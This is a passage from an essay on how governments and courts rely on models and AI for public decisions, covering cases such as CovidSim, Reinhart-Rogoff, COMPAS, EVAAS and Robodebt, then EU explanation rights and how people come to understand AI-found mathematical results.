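The analysis also shows what varying the inputs can miss. Britain's actual deaths rose faster than almost all the runs predicted, even though the ranges were wide. The simulated epidemic started too late, and the simulated government closed and reopened schools according to fixed rules that the real one didn't follow. Because the researchers varied only the inputs, a mistake in the model's structure affected every run. They also noted that the original report was not presented as a prediction of the coming months' deaths. Its conclusion that Britain would need several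 measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous held in all the tests.

### A spreadsheet that a student could open

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that advanced economies with public debts above 90% of a year's output had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Pollin lists politicians who cited the work while arguing for spending cuts, including the American congressman Paul Ryan and the British chancellor George Osborne.

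Other economists tried to reproduce the figure and couldn't. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, couldn't reproduce it for a class exercise either. His professors assumed that he had made a mistake, since he was a student and Reinhart and Rogoff were eminent, and it took him about a month to convince them that he hadn't. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) says that he then asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it.

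Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, found that average growth when public debt was above 90% of GDP was 2.2%, not the −0.1% Reinhart and Rogoff had reported. The best-known mistake, a formula that stopped five rows too early and left out five of the 20 countries, accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some years of available data and given every country equal weight, however many years it had spent in heavy debt.

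The result depended heavily on giving each country, rather than each year, equal weight. New Zealand contributed one year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Britain contributed 19 years, with average growth of 2.4%. Averaging the two countries gives −2.6%, but averaging the 20 years gives 1.9%. There is a reason to weight countries equally, since a country with decades of debt could otherwise dominate the result. But a finance minister who had asked how many years of data were behind the −0.1% would have learned that one bad year in New Zealand had a large effect on it.

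Heavily indebted countries still grew more slowly in the corrected figures, at 2.2% a year compared with 3.2% for those with debts of 60% to 90%, but the sudden collapse in growth at 90% disappeared. The New Statesman notes in the authors' defense that they had described an association, not a cause, and had not themselves called 90% a cliff.

Herndon could correct Reinhart and Rogoff's result without a deeper theory of debt than theirs because he had their working file. Once he had it, their reputation no longer mattered. But he got it three years after politicians had started to use the result. If the spreadsheet had come out with the paper, somebody would probably have found the missing rows in 2010.

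### Mistaking the model for the world

In 2019, Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith coined the term "model-land" for the imaginary world where all of a model's assumptions are true. In that world, researchers can calculate the best policy and exact probabilities. Thompson and Smith warned that people forget that this world is imaginary and treat a 90% chance in the model as a 90% chance in the real world.

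"Escape from Model-Land" describes two ways to get from a model's results to conclusions about the real world. If the same kind of prediction can be checked every day, as with weather, people can compare forecasts with events and correct the probabilities. If not, experts have to judge how likely it is that the model has left out something important. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in its 2013 report. About 90% of climate models' results for future warming fell within a certain range, but the panel said only that real warming had at least a 66% chance of falling within it. An official can use the panel's figure, which takes the experts' doubts into account, without understanding the models, but has to trust the experts' judgment about what the models lack.

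Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* in June 2020, partly in response to the pandemic models. They asked modelers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about whose interests and values a model reflects, avoid precise numbers that the evidence can't support, and admit what nobody knows. Their warning about complexity applies to CovidSim. Each added detail may make a model more realistic, but it also adds an input that somebody has to estimate, and errors in those estimates can multiply.

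One reply is that a government has to decide anyway. Nordhaus calls climate models a fuzzy telescope, and Weisbach agrees that a hazy view is better than none. A minister who distrusts the models still relies on assumptions, but private ones that nobody can inspect. In an emergency, a long list of caveats can also become an excuse to wait. The manifesto's advice therefore seems better suited to how modelers present a result than to whether anyone should act on it. In March 2020, modelers could honestly have told ministers that deaths might be half or double the prediction, and that hospitals would be overwhelmed either way.

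Ferguson shares at least one of the worries expressed in the manifesto. He thinks scientists should explain the likely effects of each policy without campaigning for one, since expertise gives them no extra democratic right to decide.

### Replacing the models with AI

AI is now entering these fields partly through *emulators*, which learn to imitate a slow simulation from examples of its inputs and outputs. An emulator can produce in seconds results that take the original hours or weeks. The team that tested CovidSim suggested building one. An official's staff could then try thousands of assumptions during a meeting instead of running the simulation 3,000 times on a supercomputer.

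Sensitivity analysis carries over well to AI because it requires only changing the inputs and observing the output. But an emulator, a model trained to reproduce a simulation's results, also copies the simulation's mistakes. An emulator trained on CovidSim would start the epidemic too late, as CovidSim does, and comparing the two would not reveal the error. Neither would comparing several emulators trained on the same simulation.

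Simple companion models can also help people check AI-supplied results. In 2025 Björn Lütjens and colleagues at MIT compared deep-learning climate emulators with a method that a student could work out by hand. It assumes that each place warms in proportion to the planet, so a town that has warmed 1.5 times as fast as the global average will warm by 3°C if the planet warms by 2°C. The simple method predicted local temperatures better than the neural networks. The networks did better on rainfall after the researchers corrected for natural swings such as El Niño. Without the simple method for comparison, a government might have paid for an opaque emulator that predicted temperature less accurately.

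Published code helps less when the code is a neural network. Outsiders can download the network and probe it, but they can't find an error by reading it, the way a student can find a row missing from a spreadsheet calculation. When an AI writes a model as an ordinary program, people can read it. In September 2025 Google researchers described a system that writes forecasting programs, scores them and improves them. In tests on past data, 14 of its programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the combined forecast that the country's public health agency uses. People can also check these programs against new hospital figures every week to see which still work. Such checks can't establish what would have happened if a government that closed schools had kept them open, because the figures reflect only the policy it chose.

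Governments are also starting to use general-purpose AI for the analysis itself. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. An official who asks such a system what a ton of carbon should cost will get a plausible number and a fluent justification, but may never see the discount rate behind it. It would be better to ask the AI for a small working model like DICE, with its assumptions listed at the top. The official's staff and the policy's opponents could then change δ from 0.1% to 1.5% and see how the price changes.

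## Reasons, appeal and consent when public decisions rest on AI

A minister who doubts a climate model can have staff rerun it with a different discount rate, but someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a public agency's computer usually can't rerun its calculations. She can appeal only if she knows what the decision was based on.

Suppose a housing agency rejects a family's application for a subsidised flat. The family might win an appeal by showing that the agency had their income wrong, applied the wrong rule or ignored something that should have counted. If the rejection letter gives only an AI score of 41 out of 100, the family doesn't know which of these to argue.

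If the agency's AI is right 98% of the time, that is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't help the families in the other 2%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency rejects 100,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of families appeal without knowing why they were rejected, about 100 of the wrongly rejected families will appeal. If the letters gave reasons, and half of the wrongly rejected families recognised the mistake and appealed, 1,000 would.

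### A prison sentence and a teacher's job

American courts have disagreed about how much a person must be able to check. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, which estimates the risk of rearrest. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

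Northpointe, which made COMPAS, kept the weight of each factor secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from showing that his scores were wrong. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his scores, such as the one that listed 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

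The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest racial bias. The trial judge had said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and this largely settled the case.

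Checking the answers can expose a wrong fact, but it can't show whether the score gives a fact the wrong weight. Judges who don't know the weights may also count a fact twice. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. A judge who sees a high score and then adds prison time because the man has no job can't tell how much his unemployment has already counted toward the score.

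Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. If that holds in Wisconsin, the state could have given Loomis an equally accurate score that he could work out himself.

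A year later, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas sided with teachers who couldn't check their scores. The scores came from EVAAS, a statistical model owned by SAS. It compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

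SAS wouldn't show its code even to the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that scores could be wrong but said it wouldn't promptly correct one, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher therefore couldn't confirm her own score without the data behind all the others.

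The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned their dismissals in 1982 because the laboratory samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. He concluded that teachers, too, must be able to test the evidence against them, so the district couldn't fire them on the basis of SAS's secrets, even though SAS was allowed to keep those secrets.

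The judge decided only that the teachers' claim could go to trial. The district settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they can't independently test or challenge.

The teachers also argued that EVAAS measured good teaching poorly, but they lost on that point because the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. A Houston teacher could therefore claim a right to check whether her score was calculated correctly, but not a right to be scored on a good measure of teaching.

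It seems odd that Loomis, who faced prison, got less protection than teachers who faced dismissal. The main difference is how much the scores mattered. In Wisconsin the sentencing judge had other reasons and said the score had not changed the sentence. In Houston the score was often the reason, and the judge didn't believe the district when it called the score one factor among several. The Wisconsin rule works if judges know what influenced them, but a judge who has seen a high score can't easily tell what he would have done without it.

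### A fault that anyone could have understood

COMPAS and EVAAS are conventional statistical tools, and they were opaque to the people they affected mostly because companies kept them secret. Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler. It used no machine learning, and its central mistake was to divide people's annual income evenly across fortnights.

From 2015 the Australian government tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. But eligibility for benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

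Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she will appear to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she will seem to owe A$5,850, when she owes nothing. (The numbers are invented, but the method is the real one.)

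A royal commission, which reported in 2023, traced who had known about the fault. Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. The government went ahead without changing the law. In 2016 it automated the process, and staff stopped checking suspicious cases. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

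The people who received the letters knew best when they had worked, but the letters didn't make clear that the government had averaged their income. Many had to find payslips from years earlier to prove that they owed nothing. A sentence such as "we divided your yearly income by 26" would have let many of them spot the mistake at once.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings of this kind, so other people with the same problem never learned of his decision. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. By then the scheme had taken about A$750 million from roughly 380,000 people who didn't owe it.

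Many people understood the fault in Robodebt, some before the scheme began. They lacked the power to stop it, and the officials who had that power either ignored what these people knew or never learned of it. An appeal that corrects one case but leaves the rule in place will also fail to stop the wider error, however well the tribunal understands the rule.

Machine learning played a larger part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a self-learning model to flag risky applications, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed these applications were not told why the model had flagged them. Even there, much of the harm came from a strict rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefits over small errors, and people had written that rule and could read it.

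### What European law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in turning the need for reasons into a legal right. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Companies and governments may still make them if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The person can generally contest the decision and ask a human to step in. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

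Consent is a weak safeguard when public decisions rest on AI, because someone who needs unemployment benefit can get it only from their government. A shopper can refuse an automated credit check and go elsewhere.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed a gap in these rules by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the bank could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would have owed her much less of an explanation.

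In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people must be told about automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, her credit score was good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), from MLex, adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it used so people can see which of their data mattered. If the company considers some of this a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

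The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and the judges noted that a complex formula would not be a good enough explanation anyway. They suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. This kind of what-if explanation concerns the result more than the system. It would help her notice that the company had an old address or a debt she had already paid. But many different changes would usually alter a result, and the company chooses which to mention. She also can't learn from such an explanation whether it was fair to use her address at all.

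The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes beyond the GDPR in two ways. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when a human made the final decision, a situation the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly don't cover.

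Much of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules in July because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the first group of systems affected includes those used for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR: information about automated decisions | May 2018 |
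| AI Act: right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August, because the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't list it among the exceptions. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The rules that oblige developers to give users the information they would need to explain a decision don't apply until then either. Until a court rules on this, people probably can't count on the new right.

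The AI Act also would not have stopped Robodebt, because it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A government could harm hundreds of thousands of people using a spreadsheet, and the Act would not apply. The GDPR is better designed in this respect, since it applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

Requiring someone to oversee an AI doesn't ensure that they can do it. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the legal scholar Johann Laux warns that organisations may just give an employee two sheets of instructions and treat the requirement as met. He would prefer to test whether the person can use the instructions, but admits that this is slow and expensive.

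### Whether citizens must be able to follow a good decision

So far the question has been what an agency owes one person, but a policy also affects people who have nothing to appeal. Suppose an AI recommends closing one of a region's two hospitals so that the other can have better-staffed specialist wards. Its past advice has been good, and it predicts that the closure will save lives overall, but neither the regional council nor the residents can follow its reasoning. Some philosophers think the closure would lack legitimacy even if the AI were right.

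John Danaher made the best-known version of this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can decide. He holds that a legitimate decision needs a good result and a fair process that people can understand and take part in. When algorithms are too complex to follow, people may be unable to do either. Danaher doubts there is an easy solution, because banning such systems would mean giving up their benefits, and human reviewers may not be able to keep up with them.

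In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power must have the right to hold it and must use it properly, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether they do. In the hospital case, residents might wonder whether the council closed that hospital because its district votes for the opposition. If nobody can explain the choice, an honest council cannot show that it was honest. On this view, the council owes an explanation to everyone, not only to the patients who must now travel further.

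A third group of arguments starts from *public reason*, the idea that a government should justify its power in terms that people with different moral and religious views can reasonably accept. John Rawls made the idea famous, and Reuben Binns applied it to algorithms in 2018. Binns argued that anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions about people should be able to justify the standards built into it. Residents wouldn't need to understand the whole system to assess that justification. They would need to know whether the AI gives a rural patient's life the same weight as an urban patient's, but not how it estimates ambulance times.

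Danaher builds on David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), which is about rule by the wise rather than by machines. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones these are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient, but that doesn't entitle her to force it on him. Estlund thinks political authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. The wise might also share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good.

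This last worry applies strongly to AI, since different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. But Estlund mainly objects to rulers whom nobody authorised, and the council is not such a ruler if it was elected, asked for the AI's advice and was free to reject it. His objection becomes more serious if the council never rejects the advice because it can't tell when it should. The council would then still have the formal power to decide, but in practice it would follow the AI's advice in every decision.

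### The case for delegating

Defenders of delegation can reply that democracies have never worked the way these arguments seem to require. Few voters can explain how a drug regulator weighs trial data or how a central bank forecasts inflation. If a decision were legitimate only when citizens could understand it, hardly any modern government would be legitimate.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of government, and officials and experts work out how to achieve them. British monetary policy works roughly this way. The government sets a target of 2% inflation, and the Bank of England decides on interest rates. If inflation is more than one percentage point off the target, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why. Voters don't need to understand the Bank's models to know that inflation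 was 11% in October 2022, or to vote against a government they blame for it.

Requiring people to understand an AI's argument before acting on it can also lead to deaths. If closing the hospital would prevent 50 deaths a year, and the council keeps it open only because nobody can follow the argument, those 50 people might fairly ask why their neighbours' wish to understand mattered more than their lives. Human decisions aren't very transparent either. Politicians give public reasons that differ from their real ones, and judges can be wrong about what influenced their sentencing.

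On this view, citizens need a council leader they can question and remove. She takes responsibility for using the AI, as she would for hiring a bad adviser. This seems right about citizens. Most of them can't follow the reasoning behind an interest rate, and nobody has shown why they would have to follow the reasoning behind a hospital closure.

### Whether the person who answers for a decision must understand it

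Both sides, including defenders of delegation, want officials to answer for what they do. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The two sides disagree about what the official has to be able to explain.

The council leader could explain why she relied on the AI, but she would have to understand the evidence for its reliability. That evidence might be that it predicted the effects of 40 earlier closures well and that independent testers found no sign of political bias. If she instead explains why this hospital should close, perhaps because it treats too few heart attacks for its staff to stay in practice, she has to understand the result itself.

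The Bank of England's letters suggest why the second answer is worth having. If nobody at the Bank understood its forecasts, then after a missed target the governor could write only that the model had been wrong, and the chancellor would have to judge the model by its results. If a good model misses the target in 10% of years and a bad one in 30%, and both were equally likely to begin with, one miss makes it 75% likely that the model is bad. A chancellor who replaced it would be wrong one time in four. He would learn even less from a year on target, which raises the chance that the model is good only from 50% to 56%. If the governor can explain that a war doubled the price of gas, the chancellor learns much more from the same miss.

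An official who answers for something she doesn't understand may also take the blame for other people's mistakes. Laux mentions Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". A human overseer can absorb the blame and protect the technology, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Laux recalls that people at first blamed the pilots after two Boeing airliners crashed, although an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

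How much an official must understand seems to depend on the decision. If a policy's results are quick and visible and the government can reverse it, good reasons to rely on the AI may be enough. They are not enough when an agency takes away someone's benefit, job or freedom, because that person may be one of the 2,000 in 100,000 whom a 98% accurate system gets wrong. Somebody must be able to say which facts and rule led to the decision, and to change the decision if either was wrong.

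Even the first answer requires the council leader to know what the AI was meant to achieve, what its predictions depend on and when they would fail. The Houston district couldn't have explained these things about its scores, because it had never checked them. But the council leader doesn't need to know how the software works, and she can rely on her staff for most of the details as long as somebody outside the council can test what they tell her.

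Legislators could apply the same idea to consent by authorising an AI for one purpose and a limited time, publishing the error rate they will accept, and voting again when the time is up. They can't approve every piece of AI advice, and a permanent general approval would be close to Estlund's rule by the wise.

### How people judge decisions they can't follow

Experiments suggest that people care about who decides and whether they can appeal, as well as about the outcome. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to rate EU policymaking by politicians, by AI, and by both together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

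Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2023) varied the details of companies' algorithmic decisions. People found a decision more legitimate when its outcome was good, which supports the defenders of delegation. Notices and impact assessments generally made no difference. When the outcome was bad, a chance to appeal made the decision seem more legitimate. Most of this benefit disappeared if the algorithm had used an arbitrary or offensive factor, such as the day of the week or someone's race. People can object to such a factor only if they know about it, so a chance to appeal may be most reassuring to people who know little about the decision.

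Explanations seem to matter more for public trust than access to the code. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) described a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud to people in the Netherlands, and varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access did, though the effects differed between the two cases.

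These studies measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to. They can help a government find out which decisions people will resent. Laux points out that people trust an AI more when they hear that a human is overseeing it, and that this trust is misplaced if the human can't do the job. A government that wanted only to be trusted could therefore appoint overseers who don't understand the AI.

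### Britain's proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

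Burnham mainly worries about AI that improves itself in ways people can't fully understand. The proposal doesn't mention benefit claims or prison sentences, or require anyone to understand a particular result. But the first aim depends on such understanding whenever testing can't show that something has gone wrong. It also matters whether the people who can tell that something has gone wrong can also step in. In Australia, a tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the government kept using it for another two years and eight months.

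## Turning machine results into knowledge people can use

An official who has to answer for a decision can usually find someone to explain the evidence. When the evidence is a new AI result, there may be nobody who can explain it until someone has studied it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Governments and companies are switching to lattice cryptography because quantum computers could one day break much of the cryptography they use now. Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth described a new attack.

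### Who had to understand the attack

Lattice systems rely on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain of these problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰⁸ of them. A typical quasi-polynomial method, with *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, needs about 10³⁰. That is a huge improvement, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. (These are textbook running times, not those of Claude's algorithm.)

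Lean had checked the proofs, so the theorems were known to be true, but people still had to work out whether the systems in use depend on the problems the theorems address, and how long the attack would take against those systems. A panel of cryptographers examined both questions in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026). They found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. They expect the attack to improve, and they advised everyone to continue the switch.

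NIST, which sets those standards, made its own assessment and said in its 3 December *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in them. An agency has some reason to defend standards it has chosen, so it helped that outsiders had reached a similar view.

A bank's security manager could act on this advice without knowing what a lattice is, but she had to know which systems her bank used and that the advice to switch still held. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), American officials urged a faster switch that same week because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, which Britain's cybersecurity agency described as a separate issue. She also had to distinguish the two issues, because a manager who confused them might have stopped the switch and kept the older systems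 that worried the officials.

Only a few people needed to understand the result in this case, because almost everyone else faced the same choice. Someone designing a new lattice system would need to know much more, including which mathematical structures the attack exploits.

### From a proof to a textbook

The panel had a narrow question to answer, and mathematicians usually want more than that from a result. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston argued that they succeed when their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes Thurston and describes five stages that a solution goes through:

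1. Generation, when a person or an AI finds a proof.
2. Verification, when somebody establishes that it is correct.
3. Exposition, when somebody writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Publication, when referees and other mathematicians accept the result and start to use it.
5. Absorption into standard theory, when it reaches textbooks, often in a more general form and with a better proof.

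AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest. Tao expects mathematics to move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, with backlogs at every later stage. Some of these backlogs already exist. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has vouched for. In several cases, the submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs.

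*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) illustrates the difference in speed. OpenAI's agents produced their 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and when Gamburd wrote, soon after its release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also used AI in their work on the same problem, but they understood what they had done, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

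Tao also thinks that a proof can be too well written. When people write up a proof, the parts they found difficult tend to show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers learn to slow down there. AI can make the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones. As a young mathematician, Tao struggled angrily through Jean Bourgain's papers, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought and later sought out his work.

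This is one mathematician's experience, but it fits the evidence that smooth explanations can give people a false feeling of understanding. Not all difficulty is useful, however, and readers learn much less from struggling with a missing explanation than from struggling with a hard idea. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

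### Explaining a counterexample

On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It holds that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample turns three numbers into three others and can be undone near every point. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so that output isn't enough to identify the input.

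Anyone who knows some calculus can check this in a few minutes, but such an example seems very unlikely to exist. It works only if a certain expression is constant, which requires up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term to be zero, while the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

Tao published an explanation the next day, building on geometric ideas that others had offered. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), a post on his blog, starts with the multiplication of simple polynomials. For example, (*x* − 1)(*x*² − 5*x* + 6) equals *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair of factors produced it, because (*x* − 2)(*x*² − 4*x* + 3) and (*x* − 3)(*x*² − 3*x* + 2) give the same result. But someone who knows that the first factor was close to *x* − 1 can still pick it out after the cubic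 changes slightly. Multiplication can therefore be undone nearby but not everywhere, which would be impossible if the conjecture were true.

Tao then turns this into a map on three numbers. A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients, so he adds two conditions. The first stops the factors from sharing a root and fixes their scale, since doubling one and halving the other would otherwise leave the product unchanged. The second sets one coefficient of the cubic to 1. This leaves a curved three-dimensional space, which Tao shows can be relabeled as ordinary three-dimensional space using polynomials.

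That last step works only for one type of condition on the cubic, and Tao admits he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why. He has replaced more than a thousand apparent coincidences with a few small ones, and can point to where they occur. His readers can also work out that the construction would fail if the two factors could share a root, because nobody could always tell them apart after a small change. The conjecture is still open for maps on two numbers, and mathematicians can now ask whether a similar trick would work there.

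### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Tao could explain the counterexample in terms of familiar operations, but an AI may have learned something people have no words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in a chess program that had learned by playing against itself.

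AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger or weaker along the preferred one. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To find out which concepts were useful, they tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero using example positions, and discarded the 97.6% that failed. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

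Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

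Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead.

With four players, the experiment can show that some of the world's best can learn something from AlphaZero's play, but it is weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but less likely for players this experienced, and call the study a proof of concept.

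The researchers also couldn't say exactly what the chess positions associated with a concept had in common. The grandmasters may have learned to use an idea without learning when it would fail, which is a large part of understanding it. Even learning this much took each grandmaster 36 to 48 difficult puzzles, and few fields have a program that can check the answers.

### Making authors show that they understand

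Institutions are starting to ask researchers to show that they understand their results. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems in the field without understanding them. It worries about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. For 2027, it limits each author to five submissions and requires a video explaining each paper.

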